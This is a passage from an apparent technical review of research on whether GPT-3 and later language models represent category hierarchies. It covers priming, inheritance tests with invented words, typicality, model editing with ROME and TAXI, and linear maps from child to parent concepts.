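Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may lack a conceptual "core", a common store of knowledge that supports many tasks and changes little from one to the next. They favour the theory that people have such a store. GPT-3's activation for a word depends on the text around it, so the model may have no stable store for different tasks to draw on.

Their own figures also fit a less drastic explanation. The next table shows how well each of GPT-3's maps matched each human map.

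| GPT-3's map from | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Most of the trouble lies in GPT-3's similarity ratings. GPT-3's features predicted people's similarity ratings better (0.89) than people's own triplet choices did (0.72). GPT-3 could therefore supply the facts needed for humanlike ratings, but it did not produce such ratings when asked for a number from 1 to 7. This suggests that the model had the knowledge but could access it more easily in some tasks than in others.

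The researchers assembled the feature map from thousands of separate answers, so a program that had memorised each fact separately, without organising anything, would yield the same map. The triplets test similarity more directly, but they mostly measure whether the respondent distinguishes tools from reptiles. In about 52 per cent of random triplets from these concepts, one option is of the same kind as the target and the other is not. In the rest, the options are both tools or both reptiles, as when GPT-3 had to decide whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise. If someone distinguished only tools from reptiles and guessed at random in the remaining cases, a map containing only that distinction could predict 76 per cent of their answers. The actual maps predicted 75 per cent of the people's held-out choices and 78 per cent of GPT-3's.

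The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 separated tools from reptiles, and that its answers about similarity depended heavily on the form of the question. It provides much less evidence about lower levels, such as snakes within reptiles. Feature lists from both people and GPT-3 showed some of these smaller groups, but people's triplets and ratings showed few of them.

Asking GPT-3 and the other models to reason step by step brought some of their maps closer to the human ones. Agreement among a model's own maps improved only in some cases and never reached the human level. The problem also appeared in FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, whose ratings did not reliably separate living things from tools. It chose "alligator" over "spanner" as closer to "shovel".

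A shorter version of the study, *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure*, claims only that such estimates hold up from task to task for people but not for language models. This claim is safer because the experiment's estimates depend on both what a model has encoded and how it handles a task, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Lime, lemon and sour

*Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on priming, the effect of one word on how quickly someone processes the next. In a typical experiment, a person sees "lemon" and then decides whether "lime" is a real word. People usually decide faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. The comparison used 6,646 of these tasks and the reaction times of 768 students.

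GPT-3 has no reaction times, so Digutsch and Kosinski used the similarity between word vectors instead. The vectors came from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into a list of 1,536 numbers. They call it GPT-3's most recent engine for capturing similarity between words, but it does not write text, and nothing in the main experiment came from the GPT-3 that critics had been questioning. Their measure is the cosine similarity

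cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.35 for "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 for "tourist" and "lemon".

On average, people reacted fastest to closely associated pairs such as lime and lemon, more slowly to looser associates such as sour and lemon, and most slowly to unrelated pairs. The model's similarities followed the same order, from highest to lowest. The type of pair explained 29 per cent of the variation in the model's similarities but only 3 per cent in people's reaction times. Digutsch and Kosinski expected this gap because reaction times also reflect tiredness and inattention, while the model's similarity is measured directly.

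The type of word pair affected the model's similarity scores much more than people's reaction times. Of the twelve types, antonyms, synonyms and members of the same category were among the most similar for the model, with same-category pairs at the 63rd percentile on average. Words that often stand next to each other in a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", were only at about the 30th. The same test on older models suggested that newer ones rely more on meaning and less on phrases.

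This counts against the crudest version of the view that language models contain only word associations. If the vectors recorded only which words stand side by side, those for "mountain" and "top" should have been more similar than those for "lime" and "lemon". The result doesn't exclude subtler statistics, because words with similar meanings also occur in similar sentences. It also doesn't show a hierarchy, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions and so can't show which word is more general. "Acre" and "land", which the database lists as a specific term and a more general one, were among the pairs on which the model and people differed most. People responded unusually quickly to that pair, but the model's vectors for it were less similar than average.

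Digutsch and Kosinski considered measuring the probability GPT-3 gave the second word after the first, but rejected the idea because punctuation changed the result too much. The log-probability of "race" was −10.27 after "car" and a space but −6.52 after "car" and a hyphen. If these are natural logarithms, the hyphen made "race" about 40 times more probable. The vectors they used instead avoid this problem but leave out the part of GPT-3 that produces answers.

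### The horse, the dog and the hooves

Unlike these studies, *COMPS* tests whether a new member of a category inherits the category's properties, and it includes results for GPT-3. Its sentences are based on a database of 521 everyday concepts and 3,645 properties. The basic test compares two concepts, only one of which has a given property. For example, a model passes if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". The inheritance test introduces an invented word as the name of a new member of the category, and a further test adds a second invented word as a distractor.

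The researchers published the scores that GPT-J, the open counterpart to GPT-3, gave to one set of sentences. Each sentence ends in "has hooves", and a score closer to zero means the ending is more probable.

| Text before "has hooves" | Correct subject | Wrong subject |
|---|---|---|
| A horse / A dog | −3.83 | −4.96 |
| A fep is a horse (or a dog). Therefore, a fep | −2.15 | −3.39 |
| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −2.92 | −2.90 |
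| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / a wug | −3.62 | −3.09 |

GPT-J passes the first two tests. It scores hooves higher for horses than for dogs, and higher for a fep that is a horse than for a fep that is a dog. In the third row, where the distractor comes first, the two scores are almost equal, with the wrong one slightly higher. In the last row, where the distractor comes between the fep and the question, GPT-J scores hooves clearly higher for the wug, which is a dog.

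The first two rows don't require inheritance. "Horse" and "hooves" often occur together, so "horse" could make "hooves" more probable without the model inferring anything about feps. With the distractor, both "horse" and "dog" appear before either ending, so the model has to track which invented word belongs to which animal.

Other models behaved much like GPT-J. With the property phrase fixed, guessing would give 50 per cent on each test. The 22 models in the main experiment, including BERT and GPT-2, averaged 69 per cent with one invented word, 59 per cent with the distractor first and 47 per cent with the distractor in between. Among the models that read from left to right, the larger ones did worse on the last test. GPT-J scored as much as 26 points below chance.

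Guessing would give 50 per cent, so to score this far below that, GPT-J must have been following something that regularly led to the wrong answer. It may have tended to choose the last invented word that the text introduced. A model that did only this would get every answer right when the distractor came first and every answer wrong when it came in between.

The plain sentences also gave a reason to doubt the good results. When a model got the basic fact wrong, for example by preferring "can fly" after "penguin" rather than after "robin", it should have made the same mistake with the invented word if it was relying on inheritance. But the models chose correctly in 41 per cent of these cases, so at least part of their success came from something other than the facts they had shown in the basic test.

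### GPT-3 on the same test

Running all the sentences through OpenAI's paid interface would have been too expensive, so the researchers gave GPT-3 a sample of 1,200 pairs from each test. They used the four original sizes (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and three later versions of davinci that had further training.

Davinci and its successors all scored between 90.5 and 91 per cent when there was one invented word, far above the smaller models' average on the full test. With the distractor in between, every original GPT-3 model scored well below chance, but davinci did better than curie, so the decline with size seen in other model families did not continue. With the distractor first, scores rose from ada to curie, but davinci's fell back towards chance. A preference for the last invented word cannot explain davinci's drop, because it would have produced a high score.

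Further training did not reliably improve performance. Text-davinci-002 scored below chance with the distractor in either position, and other versions' gains in one position were offset by losses in the other. The failure therefore persisted in the models OpenAI called GPT-3.5, including text-davinci-003.

This test bears more directly on the general rule than any other answer-based test of GPT-3. A system that applies the rule should give the property to whichever new word belongs to the right category, regardless of where the other word appears. GPT-3 didn't do this reliably. It may have had the relevant facts about horses and dogs, and even a tendency to extend them to new members, but mixed up the new words, which would be a failure to bind items to their roles.

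The researchers checked two less interesting explanations with the smaller models. "Wug" appears in published texts, often as the name of a birdlike creature, so they repeated the tests with random strings such as "kifosa". On average, a model made the same choice as before in 80 per cent of cases. The researchers also tried "a type of horse" instead of "a horse", and the choice stayed the same in 90 per cent of cases. Neither change altered the general pattern, although a few models improved with the new words.

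There are two better reasons for caution. The models received no instructions or examples, so nothing in the text indicated that this was a reasoning test, and *COMPS* acknowledges that examples might help. The study also did not test people on the distractor sentences, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-3's, though most readers would probably find the item about the fep easy.

### Category boundaries and typical members in later models

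Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychologists' 1970s studies of typicality, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. They compared these ratings with the word vectors and activations of more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, including GPT-2, BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Because the comparison used this internal data rather than the models' answers, it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

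The test of category boundaries used k-means clustering, a standard procedure, to sort the vectors into as many groups as people had used. Adjusted mutual information measured how well the two sets of groups matched, with about 0 expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The vectors that the models look up for each word scored about 0.45 on average, and those from each model's best layer about 0.55. All the models did better than chance. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size, and word2vec came close to the best scores of much newer models.

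The results for typicality were weaker. If a model's vectors reflected typicality as people judge it, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next token. The correlations were generally even lower in the layers that best matched human category boundaries.

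Shani and colleagues conclude that language models form roughly the same categories as people but miss much of their internal structure. The evidence that the categories match is good, though it covers 34 flat categories and not the levels of a hierarchy. The conclusion about internal structure rests on the assumption that a typical member should lie near the vector for the category's name. A model might store typicality in another way, or use it when answering questions, and this method would not detect it.

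They argue further that models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds the information needed to pick out an item's group to the spread of the items within each group:

L = information + β × spread

A lower L is better, and the groups that the clustering found in the models' vectors scored lower than human categories. Some of this advantage is probably built in, because k-means chooses groups to keep the spread small, whereas people did not form their categories to fit any model's vectors. L showed no relation to the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

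*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) uses a test of is-a knowledge as a preliminary to studying whether a language model can extend its categories to images. The test puts 16,903 yes-or-no questions about hypernyms to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The correct answer to 14,863 of them is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would be right 88 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore use macro F1, which averages separate scores for "yes" and "no" and would give such a model only about 0.47.

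### Spreading a new property in 2026

*Latent Taxonomies*, published in October 2026, is the newest of these tests and uses invented entities and unnamed categories. The researchers continued training models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, in sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Sentences about eight invented entities made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens in this further training, and the rest was ordinary text. The entities formed a tree with three levels of branching, and entities on nearby branches shared more properties.

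The researchers measured how much more readily a new property spread to its owner's nearest relative, the target, than control properties from more distant entities did:

advantage = log P(new property | target) − average log P(control property | target)

The advantage appeared in both Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. Properties spread more to the nearest relative than across categories, although the models gave the highest probability to facts in their training text. When the researchers removed the shared properties from that text, so that nothing indicated which entities belonged together, the advantage disappeared.

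Models trained on more ordinary text before they were trained on the invented entities generally showed a larger advantage. With the same amount of data, larger models showed a smaller advantage. The researchers suggest that a large model can memorise each fact quickly and so is less likely to represent what the entities have in common. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models learned the individual facts faster. If the explanation is right, size alone does not make a model generalise by category, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are not by themselves evidence that it did.

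The learned grouping also faded once training no longer included the invented sentences. Training on a second grouping of the same entities erased the first, and the models learned the second less well than a fresh model would have. When a prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models followed the prompt. This flexibility is useful, but it fits Suresh and colleagues' concern that what a model treats as similar depends on the surrounding text.

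The test is limited as evidence for a hierarchy because its score compares the target's nearest relative with the average of six other entities, two of which are closer to the target than the other four. The score therefore shows that properties spread more within the smallest category than outside it, but not that they spread less with each further level.

After 2023, the evidence on whether GPT-3's failures persist in later models is uneven. The distractor problem persisted at least through text-davinci-003, the last OpenAI model in *COMPS*. In 2025, open models of up to 72 billion parameters still agreed only weakly with human typicality, at least in their vectors. *Latent Taxonomies* found real generalisation by category, but in models no larger than 7 billion parameters and from families released before 2026. These studies don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would still wrongly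 attribute a horse's hooves to a dog, so the old scores may not describe current systems.

### Why the same answers fit different mechanisms

A model's answer to a question about a familiar animal could come from a stored fact, similarity to other animals or inheritance from a category. All three usually give the same answer, so more questions about familiar animals do not help to show which one the model used.

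Using invented words prevents a model from answering from a stored fact, but it can still rely on similarity. In *Latent Taxonomies*, the model could extend a property to the target because the two entities have similar activations, even if it doesn't represent their category separately.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous as correct ones. GPT-3 may have failed the distractor test because it had no rule of inheritance, or because it confused the fep with the wug before it could apply one. BERT called cars trees, although one of the probes in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* could recover a word's depth in WordNet from BERT's activations. An intervention on "bird" tests more directly whether a model's prediction "can fly" depends on that category.

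## Category knowledge changed inside the model, 2022 to 2026

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for changing one thing a model has learned and leaving the rest alone. It works out which weights to alter and by how much. They tested it on GPT-3's closest open relatives, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL (the full-size GPT-2). They edited facts about particular things, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, but others later applied the method to categories.

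### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

1. GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. They add random noise to the lists of numbers for the words "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
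3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved activation, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP, the step in each layer that transforms every token's list separately. Restoring only an MLP's output recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention's output at the same token.

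Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory. When the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", the MLP computes a vector that identifies the subject, the key k. A table of weights W then turns the key into a second vector, the value v, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. So Wk ≈ v for every stored pair. To give the subject k* a new value v*, ROME replaces W with

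W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys vary together, and including it reduces the damage to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For another subject with key k, the output moves in the same direction, by the fraction

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

An edit to "owl" therefore also affects "penguin" to the extent that their keys overlap. Saxe and colleagues give a formula of the same form for how far a new fact about canaries spreads to other items.

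Meng and colleagues tested the edits by writing 21,919 false statements and editing a sample of them into the models, one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was reworded. Similar subjects should have kept their old answers, and did so 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. GPT-J scored almost the same on the first measure (99.9 per cent) and somewhat better on the other two. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, inserted it into GPT-J just as well, but only 10.3 per cent of similar subjects then kept their old answers.

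Editing one fact could also change the model's output about related facts. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Only the profession follows from the new field. The researchers warn that an edited model will produce plausible claims that have no basis.

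The main later doubt is about where the model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that editing layers other than those causal tracing points to can also overwrite a fact, and that tracing does not help identify the best layer to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited weights. For a hierarchy, where a model stores "an owl is a bird" matters less than what else changes when someone edits it. But the doubt is still relevant because an edit may override the old category without removing it, and the model could then keep inferring the old properties from that category.

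### Turning a sparrow into a fish

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, tested whether the properties a model assigns to a thing change when an edit moves it to another category. They wrote 41 categories by hand, in six broad groups such as animals, plants and vehicles, and gave each category four members and two to ten properties. Each of their 976 edits moves one member to another category in the same group. The editing method receives only the new category, not its properties.

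After an edit that makes a sparrow a fish, for example, the model should say that it has scales instead of feathers. It should still say that sparrows hatch from eggs, since both birds and fish do. Powell and colleagues use "consistency" for correctly changing the properties that differ between the two categories, and "invariance" for keeping the properties they share. They measured both with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score about 0.25. After an edit that makes a Siamese a dog, for instance, the model has to choose whether its sound is a bark, chirp, meow or moo.

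The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was edited by fine-tuning and with ROME. A comparison test left the weights unchanged and instead began the prompt with "Imagine that a sparrow was a kind of fish".

| | New category accepted | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Statement in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
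| People | not tested | 0.86 | 0.91 |

After fine-tuning, the model called the sparrow a fish almost every time, but its answers about properties were no better than chance. Testing only the category would have made the fine-tuning look completely successful.

ROME did much better, although it failed to change the category in 22 per cent of cases. If the failed edits left the answers about properties unchanged, consistency among the successful edits was about 0.51. Even with perfect inheritance, consistency would probably have stayed below 1, because the unedited model got only 78 per cent of the shared properties right.

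Fine-tuning made "fish" at least as probable as ROME did, but the sparrow's other properties changed to match much more often after ROME. The question about scales also doesn't contain the word "fish". Both facts count against the explanation that "scales" becomes more probable simply because it goes with that word. ROME must have altered something about the sparrow that several of its properties depend on. By this report's definition, this is evidence of use, though only for about half of the properties that should have changed.

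It's harder to say why the other half stayed the same, but ROME itself may be part of the reason. When ROME searches for the new value v*, it penalises any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a". Meng and colleagues included this penalty to preserve the model's knowledge of what kind of thing the subject is, which is what a category edit aims to change. Powell and colleagues used the default settings of a public editing toolkit, with one exception, and do not report whether they kept the penalty.

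But the editing method can't be the whole explanation, because stating the new category in the prompt, without any editing, raised consistency only to 0.47. Llama 2 still gave the old property, or an unrelated one, more than half the time.

Powell and colleagues asked 19 people 100 questions each, but first told them that an entity inherits the properties of its category, using the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and therefore has scales. The model received no such instruction. The human score shows that people can follow the rule when someone states it, not that they would apply it unprompted.

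Two smaller results fit the idea that a model stores many facts about familiar things separately. Edits to rarer members of a category, such as the Pekingese, were slightly more consistent than edits to common ones, such as the Labrador (0.45 against 0.40 with ROME). The training data probably contained more separate statements about Labradors, all of which conflict with the new category. The edits also rarely worked in reverse. After an edit that made a Labrador a cow, the model should complete "One type of cow is a" with "Labrador", but a model edited with ROME gave the right answer in only 10 per cent of such cases. Meng and colleagues had found the same problem with ordinary facts.

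Llama 2 is newer than GPT-3 but has one twenty-fifth as many parameters, so GPT-3 might have scored higher. Still, these scores make it doubtful that training on text automatically produces consistent inheritance.

### Redefining the category

An edit can also change a category rather than one of its members. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, took 452 concepts and 8,767 of their instances from DBpedia, a public database that arranges its classes in a tree. They replaced one concept's definition with another's, then asked the model whether the first concept's instances still belonged to it. For example, after redefining "publisher", they would ask whether Victoria University Press is still a publisher.

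The tests included both models closely related to GPT-3. The table gives results, as percentages, for definitions from the same branch of the tree. "Instances changed" is the net share of instances that the model stopped classifying as members.

| Model | ROME: new definition reproduced | ROME: instances changed | Fine-tuning: new definition reproduced | Fine-tuning: instances changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
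| GPT-2 XL | 86 | 23 | 69 | 18 |
| GPT-J | 99 | 14 | 100 | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92 | 33 | 100 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 11 | 100 | 0 |

Results with definitions from a different branch were similar. The study's best score was about 36 per cent, for MEMIT, a successor to ROME, on Llama 2. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also applied ROME to this dataset and found that the model still treated instances as members of the redefined concept. Performance on both the edits and general tasks declined faster than with edits to ordinary facts.

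These low scores are weaker evidence against a hierarchy than they seem. Someone who reads that a publisher is a very tall building would more likely conclude that the definition is wrong than that Victoria University Press has stopped being a publisher. People often know a category's members better than its definition, so it may be sensible for a model to keep the members. In some models, the edits also held up poorly when the request was reworded. When Wang and colleagues reworded the request for the definition, GPT-2 XL's accuracy after a ROME edit fell from 86 to 50 per cent, so its answers about the category's members could hardly be expected to follow the new definition.

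The problem persists in larger models. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a newer method, AlphaEdit, to edit 13 models with between 1 and 123 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o draw up hierarchies of knowledge in biology, economics, history and physics, then changed facts at the top, middle or bottom. Edits at the bottom could reach nearly perfect accuracy with few examples, but the maximum accuracy was lower for edits at the top. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the number of dependent facts that have to change with a top-level edit.

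Edits also changed neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. *KnowledgeSmith* reports this as worse at the higher levels of its hierarchies in the introduction, but at the lower levels in the results section. Its hierarchies also mix broad topics, subtopics and specific entities, so a link between levels need not be an is-a relation. The study is better evidence that edits have uneven effects than it is about whether models apply a category's properties to its members.

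### Category membership or similarity

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a thing should take on whatever its new category implies. Rodriguez and colleagues question that assumption and name *TAXI* among the studies that rely on it. People don't extend a category's properties equally to all its members. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. A sparrow reclassified as a fish would be an atypical fish, so a model that takes account of similarity might still treat it as having feathers.

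To separate the effect of category membership from that of similarity, Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2) about an invented property, with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, a quarter with a similar non-member and a quarter with a dissimilar non-member. A bee scores 0.92 for similarity to birds, higher than a penguin's 0.82, while a cabinet scores 0.08. These scores come from a model of people's judgements about which of three things is the odd one out. The researchers repeated the experiment with similarities derived from text.

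The models answered according to category membership in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. Their preference for "Yes" also rose with similarity, and the rank correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human judgements. On average, the models favoured "Yes" for members, including dissimilar ones, and "No" for similar non-members such as the bee. The exception was Llama 3, which on average favoured "Yes" for similar non-members too.

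Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that encodes the category relation. For example, a model might answer "No" for birds and orchids but "Yes" for birds and robins. If part of the activation encodes "the second is a kind of the first", copying that part from the robin prompt's activation into the orchid prompt's should change the orchid answer to "Yes". That part may not match particular numbers in the activation, so the researchers trained a rotation to find it. They rotated both activations, copied some of the coordinates from the robin activation into the orchid activation, and rotated the result back.

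In the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, the copying worked best at the last token of the second noun, between layers 10 and 20. Across the four models, the answer matched the prediction in 80 to 90 per cent of held-out cases. The procedure used to find the rotation might be flexible enough to force almost any output. To test this, the researchers also trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No", but this always worked less well.

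The decisive test used only pairs in which membership and similarity conflict, such as birds and bees. Success fell from 80–85 per cent to 63–67 per cent when similarity was based on human judgements, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points when it was based on text. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the part of the activations that produces the inference.

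Some of the drop may arise in a later step, after the model has represented the category relation correctly. The score counts an intervention as a failure whenever the final answer differs from what membership requires, and the models' own answers already lean towards similarity on these pairs. The experiment still rules out the simplest account, in which the models look up a stored link and apply it equally to all members. The results are harder to extend to GPT-3, because all four models had received further training on instructions. Their counterparts without it, which resemble the original GPT-3 more closely, did worse in preliminary experiments.

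### Linear maps from child to parent

These experiments test only a single step of category membership, such as from robin to bird. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, which Masaki Sakata and colleagues published in April 2026, examines how models represent several levels. It covers locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Every entry has one parent, so panther falls under Carnivora, which falls under mammal, and Lionel Messi falls under soccer player, which falls under athlete. The models are Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

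The method assumes that a simple formula approximates the step from child to parent. If s is the activation for the child at one layer and o the activation for the parent at a later layer, then

o ≈ Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues estimated a separate W and b for each domain and each depth, because the step from a species to its order might differ from the step from an order to its class. Eight examples were enough for each map. They obtained W by measuring how small changes in the child's activation affect the parent's and averaging the result over the examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, they took the child's activation from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21.

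They then ran the formula backwards. An approximate inverse of W, written W†, turns the activation of a parent c into a direction among the activations of its children:

v_c = W†(o − b)

They averaged this over examples and scaled the result to length 1. The vector v_bird, for example, points to where the activations for birds should lie.

The two measures both use these vectors. For accuracy, one multiplies the child's activation with the vector of every candidate parent and picks the parent with the highest result. Accuracy is the share of children for which this gives the right parent. For causality, or intervention success, one adds a multiple of

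v_new − v_old

to the child's activation at every layer. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In one successful case, the baseball player Hank Aaron became a soccer player. In a failed one, LeBron James was to become a tennis player, but the model still predicted "basketball player".

Sakata and colleagues tested the maps on branches of the tree that they hadn't used to estimate them, so a map that had only memorised the parents in its examples would fail. For instance, they estimated the maps for locations from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. The next table compares the maps' results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of an ordinary linear classifier. The classifier can't predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so it was given some of the test data in advance.

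| Domain | Accuracy, maps | Accuracy, classifier | Intervention success, maps | Intervention success, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The gap between the measures is largest for organisations, where the maps identified the parent in 93 per cent of cases but changed the model's prediction in only 57 per cent. Still, the interventions changed the predicted parent more than half the time in four of the five domains, which is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses these directions when it names a category.

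Llama 3.2 3B did at least as well on most measures, so a model doesn't need GPT-3's size to represent levels this way. But both models were trained on far more text than GPT-3 was, and the study didn't test any models more closely related to GPT-3.

The errors show that results at different levels can be inconsistent. The maps correctly placed the dolphin in Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but at the next level classed it as a fish instead of a mammal. For the Chinese town of Leping, they gave India as the country and then, correctly, Eastern Asia as the region, although India is not in Eastern Asia. Quillian's program could make the Leping mistake only if someone had entered a wrong link, because it reached each level through the one below. Sakata and colleagues use a separate map for each level, so the inconsistency may come from their method and not from the model.

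### How many dimensions the hierarchy takes up

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the maps need only a small part of this space. Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of W†, the number of independent directions it can use, and found that the average of accuracy and intervention success peaked at ranks of roughly 150 to 250. The best rank for Llama 3.1 8B was 160, about 4 per cent of the available dimensions.

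An inverse that uses too few directions can't distinguish all the parents, while one that uses too many amplifies noise, because it magnifies most the directions in which W has the least effect. The peak at 160 dimensions is the best compromise between these faults, and its position depends partly on how precisely one can estimate W from eight examples. It therefore doesn't mean that a model reserves 160 dimensions only for hierarchy.

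### Why reading transfers and intervening does not

Sakata and colleagues also applied maps from one domain to another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but the interventions worked much less often, and for some pairs they almost never worked.

Reading is the easier task, because the right parent only has to score higher than the others. An intervention has to move the activation far enough along the directions that the model itself uses. A made-up example with a single direction shows the difference. Suppose that birds lie at +5 and fish at −5 on the direction that determines the model's prediction, and that the model predicts "fish" for anything below 0. A map from another domain finds a direction that overlaps with this one by only 0.3:

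- Reading along the borrowed direction gives 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 for birds and −1.5 for fish. The values are smaller, but every animal is still on the correct side of 0.
- A push of 10 along the right direction would take a bird from 5 to −5. Along the borrowed direction, it moves the bird by only 3, to +2, so the model still predicts "bird". The rest of the push goes in directions that don't affect this prediction.

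A direct comparison of the maps supports this explanation. Sakata and colleagues calculated how much the directions that different maps respond to overlap, and found consistently less overlap between domains than within one. The model therefore does not appear to have a single "parent of" operation that works the same way for owls and for companies. This is some evidence against the strongest reading, that the model has a general rule that works for any content, although a model could apply such a rule at a later stage that these maps don't capture.

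The arrangement of the concepts looks similar across domains. The vectors cluster by branch and, within a branch, spread out by depth. To compare the shapes, the researchers used persistent homology, which records how clusters and loops appear and vanish as balls drawn around the points grow. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts, such as film reviews. But the vectors for the hierarchies had passed through the maps and the nouns had not, so some of the gap may reflect that difference.

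### What the maps leave untested

Before the experiment, Sakata and colleagues tested each model with multiple-choice questions, using five worked examples, and discarded every relation it got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed more than half of the 4,464 research topics at the lowest level. The maps therefore show how the model represents relations it already had right, but do not measure how much of a hierarchy it has learned.

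Locations, by far the largest domain, form a part-of hierarchy, which doesn't support property inheritance. The results for organisms are the most relevant to is-a relations, but the interventions tested only whether the model named the parent, not whether it also applied the parent's properties to the organism.

Interventions had a weak effect on Qwen3 14B, the largest model. Its accuracy for organisms was 0.80 on the relations that all four models had right, but interventions succeeded in only 12 per cent of those cases. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear, but their additional results make this less likely to be the full explanation. The main experiment used a quiz format in which the model chose from a list of options. With a plain "X is a Y" prompt, interventions on Qwen3 14B succeeded in 47 per cent of cases for organisms and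 78 per cent for people, the latter up from 28 per cent. The other models also improved, and Qwen3 14B still had the lowest score in three of the five domains.

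## Category trees in the geometry of word vectors, 2024 to 2026

A language model uses unembedding vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, to score every possible next token. Google's Gemma 2B has about 256,000 of these vectors, each a list of 2,048 numbers. They stay the same whatever the text, whereas the middle-layer activations that researchers edit to change how a model categorises an owl vary with the text. If the unembedding vectors are arranged by category and level in the hierarchy, that arrangement is a fixed part of the model.

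*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) looked for category trees in the geometry of word vectors in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. It derived the geometry that would be expected if the models represented categories in a certain simple way, then compared this prediction with WordNet.

### Putting the vectors on a common scale

The angles between raw unembedding vectors mean little, because stretching all the vectors tenfold in one direction and shrinking the activations tenfold in the same direction would change the angles but leave every score the same. Whether two concepts are at right angles therefore depends on the scale chosen for each direction.

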